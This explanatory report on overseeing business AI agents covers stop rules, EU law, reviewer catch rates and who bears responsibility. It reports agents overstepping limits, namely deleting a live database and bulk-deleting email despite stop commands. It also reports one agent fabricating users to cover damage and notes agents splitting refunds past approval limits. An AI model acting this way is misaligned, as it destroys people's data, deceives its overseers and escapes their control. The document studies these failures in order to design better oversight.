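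The best argument for the rule is that a mistaken stop usually costs much less than a mistaken delay. At the assumed figures, the faulty discount cost about $117,000 an hour. If pausing a pricing agent that is working properly costs $5,000 an hour in missed sales, stopping the agent is worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious fault exceeds about 4% ($5,000 divided by the sum of the two hourly costs). An employee who is only mildly suspicious should therefore stop the agent. A rule that required certainty, or a manager's approval, would delay the stop far too long.

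There are serious objections to this rule. An attacker or an angry employee could abuse a widely available stop. Staff who have seen several false alarms may begin to ignore real ones. Some agents do work that is expensive or dangerous to interrupt. If an agent blocks fraudulent payments and switching it off would cost $200,000 an hour, then by the same calculation staff should stop it only when the chance of a $117,000-an-hour fault exceeds about 63%. The rule is therefore wrong for such an agent unless the agent has a safe fallback, such as holding suspicious payments for a person to check.

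Strict restart rules can also discourage people from stopping the agent. If the product owner must approve a restart and is away until Monday, an engineer may leave a doubtful agent running on Friday night. Everyone whose approval is required should therefore have a deputy. The case described to the Singapore group, in which an agent released a fix while the head of engineering was off work in another time zone, shows the difficulty of relying on a single approver. It also helps if people can stop only part of what the agent does, because pausing discounts above 50% costs the company less than pausing all price changes.

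People may disagree about whether to stop an agent, as when the product owner wants to keep selling but the security team suspects an intruder. A workable rule is to follow the more cautious instruction until a named executive decides, within a fixed period such as 30 minutes. This gives a temporary veto to people who don't bear the cost of lost sales, but the veto is short, and letting the product owner win by default would give the final say to the person with the strongest reason to keep the agent running. For the fraud-blocking agent, the cautious instruction may be to leave it on, so the company should decide before launch which instruction counts as cautious.

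Before a restart, somebody must also check what the agent left unfinished. ITWeb gives the example of a payment request that times out. The payment may have succeeded even though the confirmation never arrived, so an automatic retry could pay twice. An agent that resumes after an hour's pause may have hundreds of such requests waiting. The agent should not be able to restart itself or raise its own limits, since either would defeat the purpose of the stop.

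### Checking that an override is genuine

Any override instruction could be forged. The Decoder reports that in the Wall Street Journal's test of Anthropic's shop agent, staff faked a board resolution, and both the agent and its AI supervisor accepted it. A language model can judge whether a document looks plausible, but it can't confirm from the text alone who sent it.

Employees should override the agent through a control system that is separate from the agent's conversation. The system should require them to log in, check that their role allows the override, and record who gave the instruction and when. Nobody should be able to approve a blocked action, lift a limit or restart the agent by typing in the conversation, even if they claim to be the chief executive.

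The strength of the identity check can depend on what the person is trying to do. An ordinary employee login may be enough to stop the agent, because a slow procedure would cost money in an emergency. Restarting the agent or raising its spending limit should require a stronger check, perhaps with a second person. Even a stop needs some check, or a competitor could shut down a shop's pricing. The company also needs a backup method in case the login system fails.

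### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has the most explicit legal rules on overriding an AI system, but they cover only systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14, which deals mainly with design, requires that the people overseeing such a system can decide not to use it, can "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state (European Commission text, consolidated to 27 July 2026). The provider, the company that supplies the system, must build in these measures where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

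For most high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene. It does not specify how often they should do so, and it does not generally require them to approve each action in advance. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt from this rule.

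Article 26, in the European Commission's text, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters most for overriding a decision. An employee who watches a dashboard but needs a manager's permission to stop the system arguably lacks it. The article does not specify whether the overseer should come from the product team or from IT, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources.

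The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may create a risk covered by the Act, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the relevant authority without undue delay. This comes close to a legal duty to withdraw an agent's authority, at least temporarily. After a serious incident, the deployer must notify the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

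None of these duties applies yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An agent that a company buys in 2026 could therefore remain outside Articles 14 and 26 for years, even if it does high-risk work. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

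The same regulation lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, impose penalties to force companies within its remit to carry out corrective actions. These can reach 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. Such a penalty could change how a supplier designs its agents, but it would come much too late to stop an agent's bad pricing decision.

### Whether prices and features count as high-risk

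Ordinary shop pricing appears to fall outside Annex III. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas the annex covers, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds biometrics, migration and access to essential services. Pricing headphones, refunding them or releasing a new search button falls into none of these areas.

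Whether the rules apply depends on what the agent does, so a company cannot assume all its product decisions are exempt. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations and what enterprises must do*, an article by a compliance vendor, gives as examples credit and insurance scoring and tools that monitor workers' performance or allocate their tasks. An agent that uses such a score to set someone's insurance premium could therefore come under the rules, as could one like Luna, the store manager in San Francisco, if it supervised employees in the EU.

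Critical infrastructure is a harder case, because an agent such as Kiro can change cloud systems that other businesses depend on. However, this category covers safety components, and the *Digital Omnibus on AI* narrows that term. Its recitals exclude systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. Most coding agents would probably be excluded on this ground, even though a mistake by one could take down an important service.

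### The right to human intervention under GDPR

Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

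An affected customer can ask for the agent's decision to be reversed, but the employee who reviews the case may agree with the agent. Asking for a reversal also doesn't let the customer stop the agent from making similar decisions about other people.

Lawyers have disagreed about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that a person may choose to exercise. In guidelines available from Romania's data protection authority (dataprotection.ro), the EU's national authorities call it a general prohibition that applies even if the person does nothing. The article's wording favours the other reading because it refers to a right. The authorities reply that under the regulation's recitals such decisions "should be allowed" in certain cases, implying they are otherwise forbidden. Under a prohibition, a company needs a valid exception before the agent starts, whereas under a right it could wait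 for a complaint.

Human approval can take a decision outside the article. Under the guidelines, a decision is not based solely on automated processing if a person reviews the system's recommendation and considers other factors before making the final decision. A standing permission probably does not have this effect, because nobody reviews the individual case. The test in UK law is now whether there is "meaningful human involvement", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*.

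Even so, most product decisions fail the other parts of the test. The 85% discount set one price for everyone, so it was not a decision about a particular person, and neither is a feature release for all users. Personalised prices come closer to meeting the test. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) describes retailers as using both personal and non-personal data to set prices, so a company has to check which data its agent uses. The effect on the customer must also be significant. Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that the authorities wanted a more than trivial effect, and that differential pricing could qualify if it excluded someone from certain goods or services. IAPP's *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision making* reports that the authorities gave prohibitively high prices as an example.

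Charging one customer $105 instead of $100 would therefore be unlikely to trigger Article 22. Closing someone's account, or refusing a refund the customer was legally owed, would be more likely to count as a significant decision because it would affect an identifiable person's rights. An overly generous refund creates no such problem for the customer, however much it costs the company.

Other EU rules limit pricing without providing an override. *Making Personalised Prices Pro-Competitive and Pro-Consumers* (2020), a working paper, describes customers' right, due to begin on 28 May 2022, to know whether automated decision-making has personalised the price they are offered. This right doesn't let them demand a different price. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act series topic 3 personalized advertising and pricing* adds that anti-discrimination laws prohibit using characteristics such as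 race or religion to set prices.

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the proposal. A later EDRi article, *The Digital Omnibus*, says a draft compromise among member states dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament agrees its own position. The existing article remains in force until those negotiations produce a new law.

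For ordinary prices, refunds and feature releases, the power to override an agent therefore comes mainly from company policy and contracts. Osborne Clarke's (2026) marked-up text of the amended AI Act shows that the Act leaves consumer protection law in place, so customers may have other remedies. But the deployer has to write down who may stop the agent and negotiate emergency contacts, response times and help with recovery with its supplier. If the policy doesn't let on-call staff stop a pricing agent by themselves, they will probably look for the product owner first. At the rate assumed in the discount case, every 15 minutes of looking would cost another $29,000.

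## Whether human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes

A marketing manager who saw the 85% discount before it went live would probably have rejected it. Most mistakes are harder to spot, and requiring approval prevents only the ones the reviewer notices. In one recent experiment, managers caught about 40% of the errors in documents they believed an AI tool had drafted. In another, people blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions an agent proposed. Approval can still be worthwhile at those rates, mainly for decisions where a mistake is expensive.

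### The experiment with AI "employees"

Emma Wiles worked with three researchers at the consulting firm BCG to test whether managers check work differently when they think of an AI system as an employee. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant average effect on any of the main outcomes across the full sample.

The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their company listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 of them took part in the experiment. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors (job descriptions for HR managers, budgets for finance managers). Everyone in a field received the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied what they said about the author. Some managers read that they themselves had used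 an AI tool, others that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee reporting to them, and others that it was a human employee named Alex. After removing people who failed an attention check, the researchers had 813 responses, of which 713 included reviewed documents they could score.

The main measure was F1, a score that combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. Calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool changed the average F1 score by less than half a percentage point. The standard error was about 2 points, so an average effect of more than 4 points in either direction is unlikely.

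For a company deciding whether to require approval, the overall catch rate matters more than the effect of the label. Managers in the AI-tool group caught only 41% of the errors, and about 30% of their flags marked text that had no error, even though they were experienced and regularly reviewed such documents at work. But they had little time, and no real budget or vacancy was at stake, so the rate in an actual company could be higher or lower. An employee approving refunds may have far less than four minutes for each one.

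### Managers whose companies list agents on the chart

The label did seem to matter to managers whose companies already put agents on their organization charts. Compared with the AI-tool label, the AI-employee label lowered these managers' F1 score by 7 percentage points (about 16%) and raised their requests for further review by 22 points (about 44%). It also led them to assign about 9 points less responsibility for the documents to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. Wiles and colleagues found little evidence of such effects among the other managers.

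The researchers assigned the labels at random within this subgroup too, so its managers can be fairly compared across labels. But the subgroup was small. If it made up 23% of the final sample, as it did of the survey, it had about 190 people, or just over 60 for each label. The AI-employee label's effect on F1 scores differed by about 8 points between the two sets of managers (95% interval roughly 1 to 16). The evidence on further review is stronger, while the evidence on perceived responsibility is weaker, significant only at the 10% level. Researchers who look at many outcomes and subgroups will also find some differences by chance. Wiles and her co-authors say they registered their outcomes in advance, but they don't say they registered this subgroup.

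The result also doesn't show that putting an agent on the org chart makes managers careless. Companies that did so were larger on average, and their managers were less senior. The researchers found that company size, daily AI use and working in the technology industry did not explain the pattern. Managers in the AI-tool group also read that they had only recently started using the tool, whereas ALEX-3 was described as having been on the team for six months. Some may have checked the tool's work more closely because it was new.

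Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, told Fortune that people who ask a colleague to check the AI employee's work are passing the buck, which may be too harsh. The researchers rewarded managers for requesting another review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and penalised them if they had caught more. Most managers in this subgroup probably had caught fewer than half, so asking for help was usually the right choice. The researchers estimate that the AI-employee label made the subgroup's requests match their performance about 17 points more often. With the label, these managers checked the work less well but seem to have been better at recognising when somebody else should look.

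Accounts of the experiment differ, and some leave out the subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of a Harvard Business Review article, reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors. Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026) also describes the effect as if it applied to everyone who received the AI-employee label. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* correctly limits the 16% drop to the subgroup.

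The 16% and 18% figures probably measure different things. In the researchers' preliminary draft of March 2026, 16% is the fall in F1 score. The share of errors caught in the subgroup fell from 37% to about 30%, a drop of roughly 19%, which is closer to BCG's 18%. A July 2026 version keeps the 16% result for the subgroup, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The March draft dates the fieldwork to January 2025, more than a year earlier. None of these other accounts gives a date, so January 2025 could be right or a misprint for 2026.

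### Approving without looking

The managers in that experiment reviewed finished documents, but an agent sends approval requests while it works, often many times a day, and the reviewer may be busy with something else.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the US who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve or deny every action. A second group saw only the actions an AI model had flagged. A third group decided in advance, for each of four kinds of action, whether the assistant could always go ahead, had to ask, or could never do it.

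People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions combined, or about eight seconds per decision. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which a real traveller might appreciate. It is harder to explain why 12 of them let it permanently delete an old work timesheet when nobody had asked it to.

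The group with standing rules did worst, blocking 97 of 245 unrequested actions, or about 40%. The rules let through only 15 of these actions. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Having set a rule may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this. Yan also recruited some of this group after the other two groups, which makes the comparison less reliable.

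Professional developers also approve some agent actions without checking them closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and changing live systems. Of these people, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was similar, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. This makes some sense, because a command can delete a database without leaving any trace in the code they review.

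Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Awareness probably doesn't make people careless. The gap may arise because heavy users both hear about more incidents and grow tired of the prompts, although it remained after controlling for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, so it is better evidence that the habit exists than of how common it is.

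*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of file damage by agents and attributes 105 partly to failures of user review. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information, for example by showing a short command to run a script but not what the script would do. A few reports involved both problems.

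Someone reviewing the deletion at PocketOS might have faced the same difficulty. If the prompt had shown only a command and a storage volume's ID, a busy developer working in the test environment could easily have approved it. The developer would have been much more likely to catch the mistake if the prompt had said that the command would permanently delete the live customer database. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. Its participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time, so a clearer prompt will help only if people don't see it too often.

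### When approval is worth its cost

Suppose a company is deciding whether a person should approve each of an agent's decisions. Without approval, its expected loss on each decision is the chance of an error multiplied by the loss the error causes. With approval, it still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, and it also pays for every review, including the cost of delay. Approval saves money when

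chance of an error × loss from the error × chance the reviewer catches it > cost of review and delay

The table applies this to a cheap refund and a costly price change. The 41% catch rate comes from the AI-tool group in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues. It is only illustrative, because nobody in that study reviewed refunds or prices. All the other inputs are assumptions.

| | $40 refund | Price change on a flagship device |
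|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error (assumed) | 2% | 0.5% |
| Loss from the error (assumed) | $40 | $350,000 |
| Chance the reviewer catches it | 41% | 41% |
| Expected saving per review | $0.33 | $718 |
| Cost of review and delay (assumed) | $0.60 | $120 |

Having an employee approve each refund costs more than it saves. Each review costs $0.60, made up of $0.50 for one minute of the employee's time at $30 an hour and $0.10 for making the customer wait. Reviewing 1,000 refunds therefore costs $600 and prevents about $330 of losses. A company that assumes its reviewers catch every mistake would expect to prevent $800 of losses and would wrongly decide to require approval. At a 41% catch rate, approval saves money only on refunds above about $73, if larger refunds are no more or less likely to be wrong.

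Having a person review each price change is clearly worthwhile, even if the catch rate falls to 30%. But the reviewer misses 59% of the errors, which leaves an expected loss of more than $1,000 per price change. A second reviewer who caught 41% of the remaining errors would save another $423 and cost another $120. If each reviewer relies on the other to check, though, the company pays for two reviews and gets little extra protection.

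A price floor changes the result. If the shop system already rejects very low prices, the worst remaining mistake might cost $20,000 instead of $350,000. The expected saving from approval then falls to $41, which is less than the $120 that approval costs. Companies should therefore set their automatic limits before choosing which decisions still need a person.

The formula also leaves out the cost of good decisions that reviewers wrongly block. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action denied about 6% of the actions the user's task required. If wrongly refusing a refund costs $5 in complaints and extra work, a 6% error rate adds about $0.30 to the cost of each review.

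More seriously, the catch rate isn't fixed. In research described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that more reliable AI makes it harder and more expensive to motivate people to check it. If an agent's error rate on $40 refunds halves to 1% and reviewers relax, catching 30% of errors instead of 41%, the saving per review falls from $0.33 to $0.12. The approval step loses almost two-thirds of its value, though the company may still be better off overall because the agent makes fewer mistakes.

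Reviewers may check too little even if they aren't lazy or biased, because they bear the effort of checking while the company bears most of the loss from a missed error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a mathematical model of this choice. In the model, perfectly rational workers can delegate too much and check too little, and small differences in how well people can verify the AI's work can produce large differences in whether they check it. Measuring reviewers by how many requests they clear will probably make the problem worse.

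Companies can estimate their own catch rate by occasionally putting known errors into the approval queue and recording how often reviewers stop them. Each test action must be harmless if someone approves it, such as a refund to a dummy account. The measured rate would be a much better figure for the formula than one from an experiment on budgets and job descriptions.

### Reviewing only the exceptions

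If approval is worth a reviewer's time for a $500 refund but not for a $40 one, the obvious policy is to send only large refunds to a person. A company could also require approval for actions that can't be reversed or that differ sharply from the agent's usual behaviour. PwC UK's *Human oversight* describes companies doing nearly the opposite, checking routine, low-risk decisions while more important ones get little or inconsistent scrutiny. PwC sells advice on oversight, but its criticism is consistent with the evidence on fatigue, because every unnecessary approval request uses up reviewers' attention.

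Yan's results also support having people review only flagged actions. Reviewers who did this made 10 decisions instead of 18 and blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for those who saw every action. That difference is small for a group of this size. Developers seem to want a similar arrangement, as 65% of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

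Somebody has to decide in advance what counts as an exception, and the most damaging error may be one that nobody thought of. The AI model in Yan's experiment flagged all seven unrequested actions, so the experiment tested how well people judge flagged cases but not what happens when the filter misses one. In a separate test, Yan built a system that sorted agents' tools by their likely consequences, such as spending or deleting, and simulated a rule forbidding each category. The system failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked. Sending the cases it was unsure about to a person reduced this to 11%, but the system had misclassified the rest with confidence.

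Some harmful decisions also look ordinary when reviewed one at a time, like small refunds that each stay within a spending limit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. An agent may produce a series of small refunds like this while looking for another way to finish its task. If a reviewer refuses a $200 refund, the agent might issue four refunds of $50.

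Reviewing the exceptions plus a random sample of the decisions that no rule flagged is usually a better answer to this objection than reviewing everything. A person spending eight seconds on each request is unlikely to notice an error that nobody predicted, especially if the evidence isn't on the screen. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 small refunds a day and a new fault makes 5% of them wrong. Checking 20 random refunds a day, after payment so that customers don't have to wait, would cost about $10. If reviewers caught 41% of the wrong refunds they checked, the company would have a 34% chance of finding the fault on the first day and an 87% chance within five days.

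Sampling can't prevent a single disastrous action, such as deleting a database, because the check comes after the damage. For agents that can do this kind of damage, the company can instead require a person to approve every action that isn't on an allowlist, including actions nobody expected. This produces more approval prompts, at least at first, and staff under pressure will want to keep adding to the allowlist. The list can also include actions that aren't safe. For example, running a familiar setup script may seem safe to approve permanently, but someone could later change what the script does.

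## Whether anyone is responsible when nobody approved

If an employee approved an agent's mistake, the company at least knows whom to ask about it. But some philosophers think there may be nobody to fairly blame when nobody approved the action, which they call a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias made the case for this idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004), long before companies let AI agents set prices or issue refunds.

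### Matthias's argument

In outline, Matthias reasons as follows.

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for the results when it works as described, and the manufacturer answers when it does not.
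3. A machine that learns can act in ways that its maker could not predict and its operator could not supervise.
4. Nobody has enough control over those actions, so it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible for them.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer used a sound learning method, but could not have predicted this failure because the lift has since adjusted its own settings. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such errors beforehand, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias thinks society cannot realistically do without machines like this, so he expects the gap to widen.

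AI agents fit the argument imperfectly. Unlike the lift, the language model in a company's agent usually doesn't keep learning while it works. But it can respond differently to each new instruction or document, and its makers still depend largely on tests to find out how it will behave, as Matthias said of neural networks in general. Supervision can also be impossible, as when an agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene.

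The step from prediction to control is weaker, because people can often limit what a machine does without predicting what it will try. Nobody at the electronics company could have predicted every price its system might post, but a minimum price in the shop would have stopped the 85% discount. The lift's maker could likewise have added a rule that nobody waits more than five minutes. Matthias could fairly answer that people set limits only against harms they have thought of, so limits narrow the gap but don't close it.

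### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum raised a different difficulty in 1996. When many people contribute to a computer system that does harm, each person's share can look too small to deserve blame. This is the problem of many hands, a phrase that NEBHE, a higher-education body in New England, credits to the political scientist Dennis Thompson. Unlike in Matthias's cases, where nobody had enough control, several people here had some control, and each can blame the others.

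At PocketOS, somebody stored a token where the agent could read it, Railway let that token do far more than its purpose required, and Cursor, by Crane's account, relied on written warnings. It would be a poor excuse for people at any of these companies to say that their own choice would normally have done no harm. If a shop is burgled because two employees each forgot one of the two locks on the back door, either of them could have prevented it, and neither is less careless because the other forgot too.

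Finding out who made each choice can still be hard, especially in a complex system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out. Good logs and a named owner make it easier, but they help less when harm comes from a combination of factors that nobody anticipated, which Alex Reinhart calls the problem of many causes in *The many-hands and many-causes problems*. In that case, a company could know who did what and still find nobody who should have foreseen the harm.

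### What people chose

The most direct reply to Matthias is that an agent acts only because people chose its goal, gave it access and put it to work. Jerry Caviston, chief executive of the software company Archive360, told ITPro that the supplier may be partly responsible for a defect, but that a company that lets an agent into its own systems cannot simply blame the supplier for the harm.

This reply works well when the company gave standing permission. If marketing staff were allowed to publish prices without a check, somebody decided that in advance, and it is reasonable to ask that person why. The reply may work even better when the company had an approval rule but nothing enforced it. The rule shows that people at the company already thought the action too risky for an agent to take alone, so they cannot easily claim they didn't foresee the danger.

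This argument is less convincing when the agent went beyond its authority. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, a student essay, Kida Chung-Ta Huang (2026) distinguishes authorising single operations from authorising the outcome they add up to. A user might approve 47 operations, each plausible, without approving the result. Huang retells how an entrepreneur was building a product with Replit's coding agent and wrote his main constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 executives' records and made up 4,000 users to cover the damage. The entrepreneur had chosen the tool and the task, but he had hardly chosen to have records deleted and users invented.

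He may still have been at fault for trusting written constraints to protect data that the agent could delete. A company that enforced its limits technically would have a better defence. In the Singapore group's real case, an agent released a fix without approval. If it got round a working check to do so, the people at that company had tried to prevent exactly what happened.

### Foreseeing that something will go wrong

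Another reply is that people know agents are unpredictable, so they cannot use surprise as an excuse. Matthias anticipates this in a footnote. He writes that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no error, so the figure does not help decide who is responsible.

Matthias is right about the particular error, but a manager who puts an agent to work is deciding about thousands of actions. Suppose a refund agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong. The manager should expect about 20 wrong refunds a day, and if the errors are independent, the chance of a day without any is less than one in 500 million. The manager cannot know which customers will be affected, but can decide whether 20 is acceptable and how those customers can complain. Matthias concedes something similar in another footnote, where he says a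 manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers. The manufacturer would then be responsible for taking the risk, even if nobody is responsible for the particular failure.

This reply is most useful for standing permissions, because they usually cover repeated actions whose error rate the company can measure. It also applies to an unenforced approval rule, since anyone who runs an agent should know that models sometimes fail to follow instructions. When an agent exceeds its authority, whether the reply works depends largely on how specific the foresight has to be. Every driver knows that cars crash, but we do not blame drivers for every crash. In the Singapore group's hypothetical, Alice could have foreseen that her assistant might book the wrong class, but it is much less clear that she should have foreseen it breaking into a cloud service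 to book the right one.

What people should foresee also changes as incidents become public. Before April 2026, a small company might not have considered that a coding agent could find a forgotten token and use it to delete a live database. That excuse has been weaker since the PocketOS deletion made the news. Courts decide liability by their own tests of foreseeability, which may not match a moral judgement.

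### Accepting responsibility in advance

A person can also agree beforehand to answer for something they will not control. Matthias starts from a version of this idea, in which someone who follows the manual when operating a machine shows that they accept responsibility for the results. He thinks this doesn't work for learning machines because no manual can specify what they will do.

However, people can accept responsibility for things they do not control. Somebody who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay it if the friend does not, even though they cannot make the friend pay. A product owner could guarantee an agent's decisions in much the same way. Daria Hvizdalova, head of AI adoption at the software company Make, told ITPro that if nobody's name is on an important AI workflow, "it shouldn't be running". ITPro adds that the named owner must have the authority to change or suspend it.

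The loan also shows the limit of this reply. The guarantor owes the money but is not to blame for the default. In the same way, an owner who accepts responsibility for an agent becomes accountable for its errors but is not to blame for them.

Responsibility also depends on what the owner agreed to. This is fairly clear with a standing permission, because the owner knows which class of actions the agent may take. If the owner accepted the role after IT had promised an approval gate, and nobody built it, the people who promised it should answer for its absence. If the agent exceeds its authority, the owner's agreement may not cover the result. A manager who agreed to answer for refunds of up to $50 did not obviously agree to answer for a break-in at another company. An agreement also carries very little moral weight if the manager would have lost their job by refusing.

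### When everyone took reasonable care

Suppose a retailer tests its pricing agent thoroughly, gives it narrow access, blocks discounts above 30% and has staff watching for odd prices. One night a supplier starts listing a product's cost per item instead of per pack. A competitor is holding a sale, so low prices look normal, and the agent cuts the price by 29%. The retailer loses money on several hundred orders before anyone notices. With hindsight, somebody could have added another check, but it would be harsh to call anyone careless for not doing so.

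All the replies still apply to some extent. People chose to use the agent, they knew it would sometimes be wrong, and a manager may have agreed to answer for it. These facts establish who must explain the loss and deal with it, but not that anyone deserves blame. Matthias accepts that blameless accidents already happen. If a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a slow radio link, he says, nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost, for example through taxes or insurance. He worries that learning machines will produce many more such cases.

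So someone can be accountable for a decision even when nobody is to blame for it. Cases where nobody is to blame may also be rarer in business than Matthias's argument suggests. Most incidents in which agents have caused losses involved an obvious omission, such as a missing price limit, a token that granted too much power or a role with permissions that nobody expected. But this is weak evidence about careful companies, because a blameless failure makes a less striking story and may never reach the press.

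Management experts have a similar disagreement. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale*, 69% of an international panel agreed that holding agentic AI accountable requires new management approaches. Another 25% disagreed and warned that "AI exceptionalism" could distract from holding people and organisations accountable. The two sides are closer than the vote suggests, because a company may well need new controls for an agent that can make thousands of decisions in a morning, while the same people remain answerable for those decisions.

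Some researchers would also attach obligations to the agent itself. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) compare agents with ships. When a ship causes harm and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. A court could similarly seize an agent's operating funds without deciding whether the agent is conscious.

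The proposal makes most sense for agents without an identifiable owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. A retailer's pricing agent, however, has an identifiable owner with an address and a bank account. Customers could even be worse off if the retailer could send them to an agent that had only $200.

### The moral crumple zone

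The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Matthias worries that nobody will be responsible, while Elish worries that people will blame the wrong person, usually whoever was nearest. Both problems can occur together, because a company that cannot explain why its agent acted can still easily find out who was using it.

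A reviewer who has eight seconds for each request and sees only a command and an ID number can refuse, but has little chance of knowing when to. An employee who ignores a clear warning that a command will delete the live customer database had the information needed to refuse. People like the Meta researcher described by Huang fall between these two. She let an agent sort her email, and it began deleting messages in bulk and kept going despite repeated stop commands from her phone, until she shut down the process manually. One could criticise her for giving the agent that access, but hardly for failing to supervise it.

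Amazon's account of the December 2025 AWS outage has some features of a moral crumple zone. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", which directs attention to the engineer, although Kiro reportedly chose to delete the environment, the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and management was pressing staff to use the tool. This explanation also protects Kiro, which Amazon sells.

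Amazon argues that the access controls were at fault and that users configure what Kiro may do, which implies that the engineer had control. If the engineer personally widened the role and switched off Kiro's requests for authorisation, "user error" is a fair description and Elish's term does not apply. If the engineer did not know how much the role allowed, "user error" probably blames the wrong person. Amazon has not published enough to show which is true.

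Its explanation of the retail incident in March 2026 is easier to assess. An engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated wiki. The engineer could have checked the advice, so they had more control than Elish's term implies. But calling the incident entirely a user error ignores whoever left the wiki out of date and let the tool rely on it.

### Whom managers blame

Managers disagree about whom to blame, and survey results on the question differ widely. When Wharton asked about consequential AI errors, the user, the user's manager and the risk team each received about a quarter of the answers, and the vendor received about 10%. The question comes from *The Adaptive Advantage*, a study Wharton published on 13 October 2026 as Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026). The full sample was 1,416 leaders and employees in the US, according to Business Wire's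 *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026).

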